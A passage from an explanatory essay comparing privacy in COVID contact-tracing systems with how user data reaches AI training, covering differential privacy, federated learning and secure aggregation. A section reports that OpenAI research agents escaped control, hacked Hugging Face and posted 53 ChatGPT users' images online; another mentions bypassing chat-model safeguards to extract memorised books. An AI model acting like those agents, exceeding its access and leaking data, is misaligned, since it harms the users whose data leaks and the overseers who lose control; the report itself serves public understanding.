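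"Unlinked" therefore meant only that the packets shared no identifier. Anyone else with access to the server's data could have regrouped them the same way. The regrouped packets would not have included a name, and the postcode district they gave would have had about 20,000 residents. But someone who knew which phone a neighbour used, and when the app had notified the neighbour, might have found the neighbour's packets. They would then have learned how long the exposure lasted and whether the neighbour reported a positive test, though not whom the neighbour had met.

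Levy had argued that the centralised app's contact graph carried no re-identification risk, because its only labels were a pseudonym, a postcode district and the contacts themselves. The regrouping suggests he was too confident. A few coarse details can single someone out in a small group, and here the group was the people notified in one district on one day. The same details made the study possible, so removing them would have improved privacy but limited what the researchers could learn.

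### Private analytics in the United States

Apple and Google built a system that left much less to regroup. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes how US health authorities could obtain totals from users who opted in, without any organisation seeing an individual phone's answers. It works as follows:

1. The phone turns each measurement into a row of zeros and ones, with one position for each range of possible answers. It occasionally flips a digit at random.
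2. It splits each digit into two shares. One is a random number and the other is the digit minus that number. It encrypts one share for the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a non-profit organisation, and the other for the National Cancer Institute, a government body.
3. A server run by Apple or Google checks that the message came from a genuine phone. It removes the internet address and exact time and forwards the shares, which it cannot read.
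4. ISRG and the Cancer Institute each add up the shares they receive. MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, combines the two sums and shows the total to the health authority.

Suppose three phones each report whether they displayed a notification, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. To keep the numbers small, the arithmetic wraps round at 100, so 101 becomes 1 and −1 becomes 99. The example leaves out the random flips for now.

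| Phone | Answer | ISRG's share | Cancer Institute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Bob | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Carol | 1 | 55 | 46 |
| Sum | 2 | 74 | 28 |

MITRE adds 74 and 28 to get 102, which wraps round to 2, the correct number of notifications. The Cancer Institute cannot work out Alice's answer from her share, because a share of 64 is equally likely to mean yes with a random number of 37 or no with a random number of 36. ISRG cannot work it out either, because it has only the random number.

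Someone could try to distort the total by making their phone send shares that add up to 50. To prevent this, each phone attaches a mathematical proof that its shares add up to 0 or 1. The two organisations can check the proof together without finding out which it is.

The main weakness is that the two organisations could combine their shares and reconstruct every answer. Geoghegan (2022), an ISRG engineer, explains in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* that the partners ran the two servers on different companies' clouds to make this harder. Users still had to trust the organisations not to collude. The secrecy also made the system difficult to test, because a corrupted share looks just like a valid one.

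It nevertheless worked on a large scale. *Supporting Pandemic Response using GAEN and ENPA*, a MITRE presentation (Hankus, 2023), reports that 16 US jurisdictions had joined and that the system had processed 58.2 billion data points from them. Health authorities could see how encounters with diagnosed users varied by signal strength, duration and infectiousness, and estimate the effect of changing the settings. Hankus's definition of an encounter does not require a notification, so these totals may have included some of the low-risk exposures that the British packets left out. The presentation lists "too much privacy" among the exposure notification system's drawbacks for health authorities, which the analytics were supposed to address.

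In Washington State, researchers used the totals to help estimate what share of notifications reached infected people. *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State's digital COVID-19 exposure notification system* (Elder, Arrouzet and colleagues, 2024) put it between 1.6% and 3.7%, depending on the variant circulating. The researchers called this an underestimate because it missed infected users who did not report a test. The totals did not show whether people stayed at home after a notification, so the researchers relied on a survey for that. They also had to assume that users who opted in were similar to those who did not.

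A system like this can answer only the questions its designers have prepared. Epidemiologists with a central record can return to it with a new idea, whereas here someone has to add a new measurement to the phones and wait. Geoghegan adds that the method suits numbers within fixed limits but copes badly with text of any length, such as web addresses. It could count how many users of a chatbot clicked a button to reject an answer, but it could not collect the conversations that explain why. (Geoghegan mentions a newer method, Poplar, that can find the most common pieces of text without revealing who sent them.)

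### How much a total can reveal

A correct total can reveal one person's answer. In the example with three phones, Alice and Bob know their own answers, so if they share them with each other, they can subtract both from the total of 2 and learn that Carol received a notification. The random flips protect Carol by making the total slightly unreliable.

Differential privacy measures how much protection such noise provides. Suppose that D and D′ are two sets of data that differ only in one person's record, and that M is the procedure that produces the published result. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S:

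P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result, and a smaller value gives more privacy. A second number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. If δ is zero, an ε of 1 means no result can be more than about 2.7 (e¹) times as likely with one version of the record as with the other. An ε of 10 allows a ratio of about 22,000 (e¹⁰).

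If an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Carol received a notification, a result published with an ε of 1 can raise that estimate to 73% at most. With an ε of 10, the estimate can rise to 99.995%, so Carol has hardly any protection.

A phone can meet the definition for a yes-or-no answer by flipping it with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). At an ε of 1, it would flip 27% of answers. Apple and Google chose an ε of 8, so their phones flipped only about one digit in 3,000. This is weak protection for a single answer, but if nobody can see the single answers, the flips from every phone help to hide each person in the total. At a δ of one in 100,000, the ε for the total stays at about 8 with 10,000 phones, but falls to 0.84 with 100,000 and to 0.19 with a million.

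With 100,000 phones, the flips typically change a total by only about six. Noise therefore has little effect on the accuracy of counts for common patterns in large populations, but it offers little privacy to a small group. The stronger privacy figures also depend on the two organisations keeping their shares apart. If they collude, the only remaining guarantee is the phone's own ε of 8.

### COVI's plan to train on volunteered data

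The Mila research institute in Montreal proposed COVI, a contact tracing app for Canada. Bengio and colleagues wanted to train a model to estimate how likely each user was to be infected, when the infection had probably occurred and how contagious the user would be on each day. The inputs would include users' occupations, health and encounters. The app would base its advice on these estimates but not display them, because people might react to a number in unhelpful ways.

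COVI's risk prediction was decentralised, but training relied on users volunteering pseudonymous copies of their data to a non-profit organisation. The organisation would give governments only aggregate data. iPhone in Canada's *Feds Rule Out Montreal AI Firm’s Contact Tracing App* reports that the organisation would have kept the copies for up to three months. Mila appointed two former judges, Louise Arbour and Louise Otis, to lead it.

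These safeguards depended mostly on who held the data. Each record would have been far more detailed than a packet from the NHS app, and researchers regrouped most of those packets using four facts about a phone and its area. A pseudonym would have given little protection against someone who already knew a user's job and medical history.

The federal government had ruled COVI out by early June 2020. Patriquin (2020), in *Federal government rules out adoption of Mila Institute's COVID-19 contact-tracing app*, cites an unnamed source who said the government was worried about how much data the app would collect. Several provinces also preferred simpler apps that recorded only proximity. In Mila's own statement, *Science and innovation in times of a pandemic*, Bengio writes that the government did not adopt Mila's approach, but gives no reason. Canada instead launched COVID Alert, which used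 the Google/Apple system, on 31 July.

If the source was right, asking for consent and keeping the data from the government were not enough to reassure the government. Mila never released the app, so nobody found out how many users would have volunteered their data or how much that data would have improved the predictions.

### Adding noise to each person's risk score

A risk score like COVI's can reveal other people's health even if no server holds their data. Romijnders, Louizos and colleagues (2023), in *Protect Your Score*, describe an attacker who installs the app, meets only the victim, and checks the next day how their own score has changed. The change must come from the victim, so the attacker can work out the victim's score.

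To prevent this, the researchers added noise to the calculation so that the released score satisfied differential privacy. Their version limits how much the released score can depend on any one contact's score. They added the noise after combining the scores of everyone a user had met in a day, which harmed the predictions less than adding it to each contact's score.

They tested the method on simulated epidemics, since no health authority had used it. The main tests simulated 100,000 people, all using the app, for 100 days. Each day the app sent the 10% with the highest risk scores for a test, and those who tested positive isolated for ten days. The table shows the peak number of infections per 1,000 people when ε is 1 for each contact and δ is one in 1,000.

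| Test errors (false positives, false negatives) | No added noise | With noise | With noise and 15% tested daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 0.1% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 10%, 1% | 0.6 | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| 25%, 3% | 0.6 | 46.6 | 0.7 |

With accurate tests, adding privacy protection roughly doubled the epidemic's peak, which was still very low. With the least accurate tests, it made the peak almost 80 times as high, though still well below the simulated peak of 200 per 1,000 without any testing. Testing 15% of people each day instead of 10% removed nearly all of the increase, but in a country of 10 million that would mean an extra 500,000 tests a day. Real apps also had far fewer users than the simulation assumed, so the figures are better for comparing methods than for predicting an epidemic.

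The protection weakens when the same people meet repeatedly. In the worst case, where a user meets nobody but the attacker, each further contact adds 1 to ε. After ten contacts, ε reaches 10 and the permitted ratio rises from 2.7 to 22,000. The method therefore protects people much better from a stranger than from someone they live with. The calculation must also run in an encrypted space, such as a trusted execution environment, because the noise protects only the final score.

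Romijnders, Louizos and colleagues (2024), in *DNA*, later added a neural network to improve the predictions. They limited how much any one contact could affect its output, so that moderate noise would still be enough. Before the noise, the network raised accuracy from 0.77 to 0.83 on the scale that Ferretti and colleagues had used. In simulations of 10,000 people with an ε of 1, infections peaked at 6 per 1,000 with the network, compared with 53 per 1,000 with a purely statistical version. In July 2026 the researchers added a note that they had used an incorrect noise formula for values of ε above 1, an error that users of such an app could not have noticed. They recalculated those values.

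The noise in both papers protects people when an app uses a model, but it does not protect the people whose records train the model. Romijnders and colleagues avoided that problem by training their network entirely on simulated epidemics, so they did not need a store of volunteered data like COVI's. But a simulator contains only the patterns its designers put into it. Ferretti and colleagues had test results from real people, which let them discover that the NHS app should have given more weight to duration.

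## How user data reaches AI training, and how it has been exposed

The simplest way for a chatbot company to learn from its users' conversations is to keep them and train on them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does this by default with personal accounts. It publishes enough about the process for an outsider to follow a conversation through most of it.

### From the chat window to the training set

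Suppose Alice photographs a letter from her hospital and asks ChatGPT to explain it. Her question and the photograph go to OpenAI's servers, where a model writes the answer. Under its *US privacy policy*, updated in May 2026, OpenAI also collects her internet address, browser, device identifiers, rough location and the time of her request. It records which features she uses, what she does with them and when she gives feedback on an answer. Her account holds her name, contact details and date of birth. By comparison, the decentralised NHS app sent one small status packet a day, without the user's name.

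The conversation stays in Alice's account until she deletes it. Whether OpenAI may also train on it depends on the account type and several separate settings, which OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes as follows.

| Type of use | Training by default | Exceptions and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account (Free, Plus or Pro) | Yes | The user can switch off "Improve the model for everyone" and keep their chat history |
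| Temporary chat | No | OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety; a chat that the user saves becomes a regular one |
| Rating an answer after opting out | Yes | The whole conversation may go into training, not just the rating |
| Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, on a personal account | Yes | OpenAI may train on these sessions even if the user has opted out |
| Extra context from Codex, the coding tool | Depends on a separate setting | Opting out in ChatGPT does not change it |
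| Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, and the interface for developers (API) | No | An organisation can choose to share data where OpenAI offers the option |

A user who has opted out can still send a conversation to training by clicking a thumbs-down button. The opt-out applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

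Before training on user data, OpenAI detaches the account details and runs the rest through a version of its Privacy Filter, which removes names, contact details and account numbers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*). In April 2026, the company released a public version of the filter, which Data Privacy and Security Insider describes as a way to find and mask sensitive information in text. A text filter can remove Alice's name from her question, but it cannot remove the name printed on the letter in her photograph unless another program first reads the picture. OpenAI promises only to "reduce the amount of personal information" in its training data.

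OpenAI also allows authorised staff and contractors to read some conversations to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and, if the user has not opted out, to improve its models. It may send selected content to outside firms that label data. The company limits access to people who need it and logs each occasion, but it asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review.

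User conversations are only one source of training data. OpenAI (2025) stated that it trained its models primarily on publicly available data and data from commercial partners. A model can memorise parts of its training data, whatever the source, so Alice's words could later emerge from the model as well as from the training set.

If Alice deletes the chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, except for copies that it keeps for security or legal reasons or has already separated from her account. This separation protects her from someone who searches the training data for her name, but it also makes her copy hard to find and delete. Erasing a TraceTogether registration made the user's codes on other phones unreadable, whereas Alice's letter remains readable after OpenAI cuts its link to her account.

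### Agents and connected accounts

An AI agent, which carries out tasks for a user with tools such as a web browser or an email account, can give a company much more data than the user types. OpenAI may collect browsing data from people who use its Atlas browser, subject to their settings. Codex users can let OpenAI train on material from their programming environment as well as on their conversations. OpenAI also lists the actions people take in its services as usage data, and its stated purposes for using data include developing those services and conducting research. This wording is too broad to establish that OpenAI trains models on every click.

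Other people's data can arrive the same way. If Alice connects her email account to an agent, it can read Bob's messages to her, and Bob may never learn that she uses one. Similarly, only the diagnosed user had to consent to the upload in a centralised contact-tracing app. But Bob's messages contain his words and usually his name, which the ephemeral identifiers in that upload did not.

In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission disclosed that several global technology companies had planned to train models on data extracted from private message services through agents or similar tools. The Commission supervises these companies under European data protection law, the GDPR, but did not name them. It told them that such training was a serious intrusion on users and non-users and did not comply with the law, and they committed not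 to do it. Several also made commitments about health records and other specially protected data, though discussions on that continue.

According to the plans the regulator describes, the companies gave up this source of data before training on it. The commitments still depend on the companies keeping them and on the regulator noticing any breach.

OpenAI also lets users upload their phone's address book, a more familiar kind of contact record. The company checks which of those contacts use its services and tells the user if any others sign up later. Its policy gives this matching as the purpose of the upload and does not present the data as a source of training data. Some of the people in those address books have never used an OpenAI product.

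### Why OpenAI wants the data

OpenAI argues that training on conversations exposes its models to real problems and makes them more accurate, better at solving the user's own problems, and more capable and safer in general. It adds that the conversations help it understand what people need and prefer. It says it overrides the opt-out in Daybreak sessions because the data helps it strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse.

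These benefits are plausible, since a developer needs to see where a model fails before correcting it. People can also opt out of contributing and keep using ChatGPT, a choice that Norway's first app did not give its users.

OpenAI's explanation of its training practice gives no figures for how much conversations improve a model, or how that improvement would change if the company asked people to opt in. Norway's regulator tested whether Smittestopp's benefit justified its intrusion. Applying the same test to OpenAI would mean asking what the company gains from raw conversations that it could not get from volunteers, paid testers or counts of rejected answers.

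OpenAI does not train on business customers' content by default, so it can evidently serve a customer without training on that customer's data. This does not prove that it could do without everyone's data, since business customers also benefit from models trained on consumer conversations.

Besides training, OpenAI's privacy policy lets the company use data to run and personalise the service, do research, prevent misuse, comply with the law and, for users of the Free and Go plans, choose advertisements. The company does not sell user data or share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers, but its policy offers much weaker purpose limitation than a contact-tracing app that can only warn people of an exposure. Because the stated purposes are so broad, they may already cover a new use, which would then not count as function creep even if it surprised the person who wrote the message.

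### The 53 images

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped its control and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the hack mainly to an unreleased research model and to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The company then searched its records for other cases.

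On 25 September OpenAI disclosed an incident that involved its users. Agents in its research environment had used outside web services and sent them training and evaluation data. Most of that data did not come from users, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), which summarises the company's update. But in 53 instances, agents had taken images that people uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them on image-hosting sites. "This is not an appropriate use of this data," the company said.

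The agents could reach the images because OpenAI trains partly on user data. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026), the Reuters report that broke the story, confirmed this with the company, former employees and outside researchers. The images came from accounts that allowed training. OpenAI had put them through its usual process to remove account details and said it could not link them back to the accounts.

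The image links were unlisted, so the hosting sites did not advertise them, but anyone who has such a link can normally open it. By the time of the announcement, the hosting companies had removed most of the images, and OpenAI was trying to get the rest taken down. OpenAI said the leaks happened before it introduced new safeguards in response to the Hugging Face break-in. Those safeguards include more monitoring and attempts by its own testers to get data out.

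OpenAI declined to tell Reuters when the agents had posted the images, or whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, could not establish whether the leak was part of the Hugging Face incident. The number of people affected is also uncertain, because 53 cases could mean 53 images or 53 users with several images each (The Brussels Times, *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online*, 2026).

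The count could also rise. OpenAI was working backwards through its records month by month and expected the review to take months longer. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote of "petabytes of agent activity logs". Seetharaman and colleagues found that some earlier misconduct by the agents had gone unnoticed for months, and that many of the incidents had been uncovered by outside researchers rather than the company.

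### How the leak compares with a central contact database

A centralised contact-tracing app asked for agreement twice, when a person installed it and when they uploaded their contacts after a positive test. The ChatGPT users' agreement was weaker. The Brussels Times reports that they had consented to training, but Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, explains that their data was eligible because they had not opted out. Some may have chosen to leave the setting on and others may never have seen it, but none had agreed to have their data published.

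Removing account details resembles using pseudonyms in France's ROBERT system, and it has a similar weakness, because the remaining data can still identify someone. An image can do so directly, through a face or visible text.

Research on images from the public web shows how often this happens. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (2026) searched LAION-400M, a large public collection of images, for pregnancy ultrasounds and detected thousands of pieces of private information in them, such as names and locations. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) found credit card and passport numbers in another collection, DataComp CommonPool, and estimated that at least 142,000 of its images showed people's résumés. The researchers concluded that filtering did not sufficiently address such risks. Neither collection consists of ChatGPT uploads, so these figures cannot show what was in the 53 images, but they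 make it unsafe to assume that an image is anonymous just because it has no account attached. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices raised the same concern with Reuters.

Removing the account details also made it harder to tell the images' owners what happened. If OpenAI truly cannot connect the images to accounts, it cannot use its account records to contact the owners. A health authority with a central contact database could have worked out whom to notify after a breach.

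The largest difference is how the data got out. The signatories of the 2020 open letter worried about states, companies and hackers with access to a central record. OpenAI had given its own agents access to the images for research, and those agents could also reach the internet, so no outsider had to break in. Rules about which employees may read a conversation do little to stop a program that is allowed to read the data and able to send it elsewhere.

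The case is more direct evidence that central stores leak than the police request in Singapore. It is weaker evidence of harm, since nobody has publicly identified a person in the images or shown that a stranger viewed them. Fifty-three is also a tiny number for a service of ChatGPT's size.

It is harder to say whether collecting less data is the answer. The business accounts offer a rough comparison. OpenAI excluded their data from training by default, so agents could not leak their images from the training data unless an administrator had opted in. Data minimisation worked for those customers without anyone having to predict what an agent would do. OpenAI could also have kept the images and cut the agents off from the internet, or let them work only on data from other sources. Most of the safeguards it announced take this second approach. Like the sprinklers in White and van Basshuysen's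 comparison, they are useful only if they work the next time.

User data can be exposed even if an AI company never trains on it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit that researches AI systems, told Mills that a business user could give an agent an instruction and access to sensitive information, and the agent might then reveal some of it. This could happen while the agent was carrying out the customer's task.

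Earlier incidents at OpenAI were more ordinary. VICE's *ChatGPT Briefly Made Chat Logs Accessible on Google. Yikes* reports that thousands of conversations became visible in Google search, some with details of people's sex lives. After an incident at Mixpanel, an outside company, OpenAI notified affected users and organisations, then removed Mixpanel from its products. Keeping conversations out of training would not by itself have prevented either incident.

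### Courts and police

A court can also override a company's promise to delete user data. In 2025, the court hearing The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations indefinitely. OpenAI vowed to fight the order, citing principle and its users' trust. VICE reports that the order alarmed people who had discussed subjects such as their therapy with the chatbot and then deleted the conversations, expecting them to disappear.

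In a note added to its help page on training, OpenAI said that legal developments might affect how long it kept data from certain services. Under its May 2026 policy, OpenAI promises to remove data within 30 days of a user's request, but may keep it longer where the law requires. A court could therefore suspend deletion again without OpenAI breaking its policy.

OpenAI warns its users that the law may override its promises, which Singapore's government did not do when it launched TraceTogether. OpenAI's policy allows it to share personal data with government authorities, in some cases without a court order, to meet a legal obligation, to prevent illegal activity, to protect people's safety, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has violated its terms. The company may also keep data from banned accounts after a deletion request, and it keeps some material for safety monitoring.

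OpenAI's commitment not to re-identify de-identified data also has an exception, "unless required by law". The exception would matter only if someone could still trace the data with effort, in which case a court or a new statute might require the company to do so.

A store of AI conversations would be far more useful to an investigator than TraceTogether's data was. Singapore's police needed a user's phone or token, whereas OpenAI holds readable conversations on its own servers, so an authority can approach the company without needing the user's device. The only protection against every such demand is for the company to have already deleted the conversation. Short retention periods provide some of this protection, but a preservation order can require the company to keep conversations it would otherwise delete.

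### The enzyme dispute and the limits of a promise

Some disputes are about whether a company used data at all. CNN reported one in October 2026, in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic had announced in September that its AI model, Claude, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, thought the finding was much the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

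Anthropic had already said that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team could not access them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026). The first assurance would mean that Claude had not learned the finding from the Copenhagen conversations, and the second that the biologists had not read it there and steered Claude towards it.

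Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. The overlap alone cannot settle the matter, because two groups working on similar questions may independently find the same thing.

What the assurances cover depends on what counts as a transcript. The word clearly includes the text of a conversation, but it may not include uploaded files, ratings, or summaries and statistics that a company derives from conversations. To know whether an unpublished result is safe, a scientist would need an answer for each of these, and for the model and type of account they use.

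Outsiders also have no ready way to check the answer. An auditor would need a record of the model's training data and a log of who had opened the conversations, and would have to trust that both were complete. Even a sincere assurance can be wrong, as Balakrishnan's was about TraceTogether. The question of who had used the Copenhagen team's work on Anthropic's servers would not have arisen if the work had never been readable there. But Claude had to read the work to help with it. A contact-tracing phone never had this problem because it compared random codes by itself.

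## Training on user data without pooling the raw records

Matching contacts was a single fixed comparison that a phone could make alone, and it produced only an alert. Training a language model takes text from many people because no single phone holds enough to teach it much. The purpose is open-ended, since the developer wants a model that can also handle requests nobody has made yet. The resulting model consists of millions or billions of numbers and can reproduce parts of its training text.

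The data also starts in a different place, because a conversation with a large chat model reaches the company's servers before anyone considers training on it. The company can still limit who reads the conversation, which programs use it and how much of it the model retains.

Training resembles one part of contact tracing, the tuning of the NHS app's risk score, because both depend on patterns across many people and rarely on any one record. Several methods use this fact. Some protect the text during training and others limit what the finished model can reveal, so companies often combine them.

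The demand for user data will probably grow. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a review by Google researchers, explains that users' instructions are crucial in the later stages of training, when developers adapt a model to what people want. Good examples from a particular field can also help a small, cheap model catch up with a large one. And some people fear that developers have used up the public text on the web, which increasingly contains other models' mistakes.

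### What a model can memorise

Researchers test for memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it reproduces the rest word for word. The usual test takes 100 tokens (words or parts of words), uses the first 50 as the prompt and compares the model's output with the last 50.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with whole books on four commercial chat models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and kept asking for more. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The settings differed between models, so the figures are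 not a ranking. Across the eleven copyrighted books tested, most attempts recovered 10% or less.

This is weaker evidence about conversations. The researchers mainly chose books that another model had memorised, according to an earlier study, and a famous novel probably appears on the web many times, whole or in quotations. Alice's question about her hospital letter probably appears once. Outsiders cannot easily run the same test on conversations, because they would need the original text to compare with the output. The study does show that a commercial chat model's safeguards do not reliably stop it from reproducing memorised text.

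Models can also produce text that they never memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to repeat a passage. Capable models repeat passages from outside their training data about as often as passages from inside it, because they are only copying the prompt. A fair test of memorisation therefore compares training text with similar text that the model was not trained on. Someone who notices a chatbot producing a sentence like one of their own would need the same comparison, since many sentences are easy to predict.

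### Federated learning

In federated learning, devices train a model on their own data and send back the changes to the model instead of the data. Kerkouche, Zunker and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially private federated learning for localized control of infectious disease dynamics*, applied it to a problem close to contact tracing. Local health authorities in Germany hold detailed records of infections that they often cannot share. The researchers treated each of the country's 400 counties as a participant, using published COVID-19 case counts as a stand-in for the confidential records. They trained a small shared model to forecast a county's cases a week ahead from its previous ten days. Each round of training had four steps:

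1. The server picks some counties at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each of these counties trains the model on its own case counts.
3. The county subtracts the old model's numbers from the new ones and sends the server only the difference, which is its update.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the shared model.

If w stands for the shared model, w(k) for county k's retrained version and m for the number of counties taking part, then:

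new w = w + (1/m) × Σ (w(k) − w)

The case counts never leave the county, but the update computed from them can reveal them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. The keyboard's model commonly has at least one number for each word in its vocabulary, and training changes that number only if the user has typed the word. If Alice types "biopsy", anyone who sees her update can tell, because the number for "biopsy" has changed.

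Recovering whole sentences is harder, but possible. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) considers a server that follows the rules but tries to reconstruct a participant's text from the update. In an attack on a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the reconstructions overlapped with the original text by more than 70%, measured by single words, even with a small amount of random noise added to the update. The same noise almost completely defeated the best earlier attack. So although federated learning keeps the raw text off the server, it does not by itself keep the contents secret.

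Google tried federated learning on Gboard, its phone keyboard, in 2017, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). The method suits a keyboard unusually well because the phone already holds the text and the next word the user types shows whether the prediction was right, so nobody has to read or label anything. Google has also used it to suggest emoji and to help people select text on Android phones, and Daly and colleagues report that Apple and Meta run large federated systems too. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, write that adapting small models to mobile typing improved Google's main performance measures by 3% to 13%.

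Daly and colleagues put the practical limit for these models at about 10 to 20 million parameters, because of what phones can compute, store and send. Even a small chatbot, with a billion parameters, is at least 50 times larger. Training only a small add-on to a large model would raise the limit, but they thought that billions of parameters would remain out of reach. Phones also take part only when idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, so people whose phones rarely meet those conditions have less influence on the model.

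### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the average of the users' updates, and secure aggregation lets it calculate their total without seeing any individual update. Exposure notification analytics in the United States did this by splitting each phone's contribution between two organisations. Bonawitz and colleagues showed how to do it with one server, by having the phones work together to disguise their values.

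Suppose Alice's phone holds the number 5, Bob's holds 9 and Carol's holds 2. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. The mask is 3 for Alice and Bob, 8 for Alice and Carol, and 6 for Bob and Carol. In each pair, one phone adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it.

| Phone | Value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | +3, +8 | 16 |
| Bob | 9 | −3, +6 | 12 |
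| Carol | 2 | −8, −6 | −12 |
| Total | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct total of 16. Alice's phone also sends 16, but only by coincidence. In a real system the arithmetic wraps round, as in the American analytics, so each masked number is equally likely to take any value in the range. An update can contain millions of numbers, and the phones mask every one.

Phones often drop out halfway. If Carol's battery dies before her phone sends its number, the server adds 16 and 12 and gets 28, although Alice and Bob's values add up to only 14. The extra 14 comes from the masks they shared with Carol. To fix this, every phone gives the others encrypted pieces of its secrets in advance, so the remaining phones can combine their pieces to reconstruct Carol's masks.

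This repair creates a new risk: if Carol's message arrives late, after the server has received what it needs to remove her masks, the server could read her value. To prevent this, each phone also adds a random number of its own. The other phones will help the server remove either Carol's shared masks or her own random number, but never both.

The total is exact apart from rounding, so secure aggregation barely reduces the model's quality. With about 1,000 phones each sending a million numbers, each phone transmits 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. The protocol still works if up to a third of the phones drop out. Google has used secure aggregation to train Gboard's language models and Android's text selection, with thousands of phones in each round.

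A dishonest company could fill a round with fake phones and subtract their values from the total to reveal a real user's value. Daly and colleagues describe defending against this as an open problem.

Even a correctly computed total of participants' updates can reveal what people wrote. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, November 2026) demonstrates this with an attack by an ordinary participant. Every participant receives the shared model before and after a round, so the attacker can calculate the average update and subtract their own contribution. The attacker's program then guesses sentences that might have produced the remainder and checks each guess against it. When a guess is right, the program subtracts that sentence's effect, which makes the other sentences easier to find. In the best case it recovered 80.2%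 of the other participants' sentences exactly, and every sentence it returned was genuine.

The researchers attacked a plain average without added noise. The amount of text also matters, and their totals contained at most four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension, the number of values it uses to represent each token. For a model with a hidden dimension of 2,000, that would be 8,000 tokens, and a round with thousands of phones would probably contain far more. The result still matters because, as in decentralised contact tracing, hiding data from the server's operator does not necessarily hide it from other users.

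Google's newest version of secure aggregation is easier for phones to join. The two earlier generations required phones to stay online through several exchanges of messages, which limited their use. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, May 2026) introduces a protocol in which each phone sends a single message. Small committees of phones then help the server decrypt only the total, with noise added. Google is using the protocol for analysis rather than training, to measure how well SafetyCore, an Android service, detects unwanted content on the phone.

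### Clipping, noise and what they cost

Differentially private training limits each participant's influence on the model in two steps, which Kerkouche and colleagues applied to the German counties. They treated each update as an arrow with a length and shortened any update longer than a fixed limit S. This is called clipping:

clipped update = update ÷ max(1, length ÷ S)

The limit on an update's length, S, is set at 0.5. An update of length 2 is four times the limit, so the county divides it by 4. An update of length 0.3 stays as it is. The server then averages the clipped updates and adds random noise with a standard deviation of S × c ÷ m, where m is the expected number of participants and c is larger for stronger privacy. Larger groups therefore need much less noise for the same protection. If c is 1, the standard deviation is 0.01 with 50 participants and 0.0001 with 5,000.

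At an ε of 2, the forecasts were nearly as good as those made without privacy protection. For November 2020, the private model explained about 94% of the variation in cases, compared with 95% for the ordinary model. For March 2022, the figures were 88% and 93%. Below an ε of 0.5, the forecasts were unusable. The researchers also tested the method on made-up figures for Germany's 10,786 communities, but adding noise did not make those forecasts worse. They took this as a sign that something was wrong with the test data and withheld the scores.

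Forecasting one number from ten others is much easier than writing text. The best evidence for language at scale comes from Gboard. By late 2024 Google had launched more than 30 keyboard models with differential privacy, and by July 2025 every Gboard language model trained on user data had this protection. The ε of the earlier models ranged from 0.994, which is fairly strong protection, to 13.69, which allows a ratio of about 880,000 and is very weak protection. Users also have to trust Google's server to add the noise, as Xu and Zhang acknowledge.

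General-purpose language models are a harder test. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google trained it on the same mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles as the earlier Gemma 2 models. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) compared the model with Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

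| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
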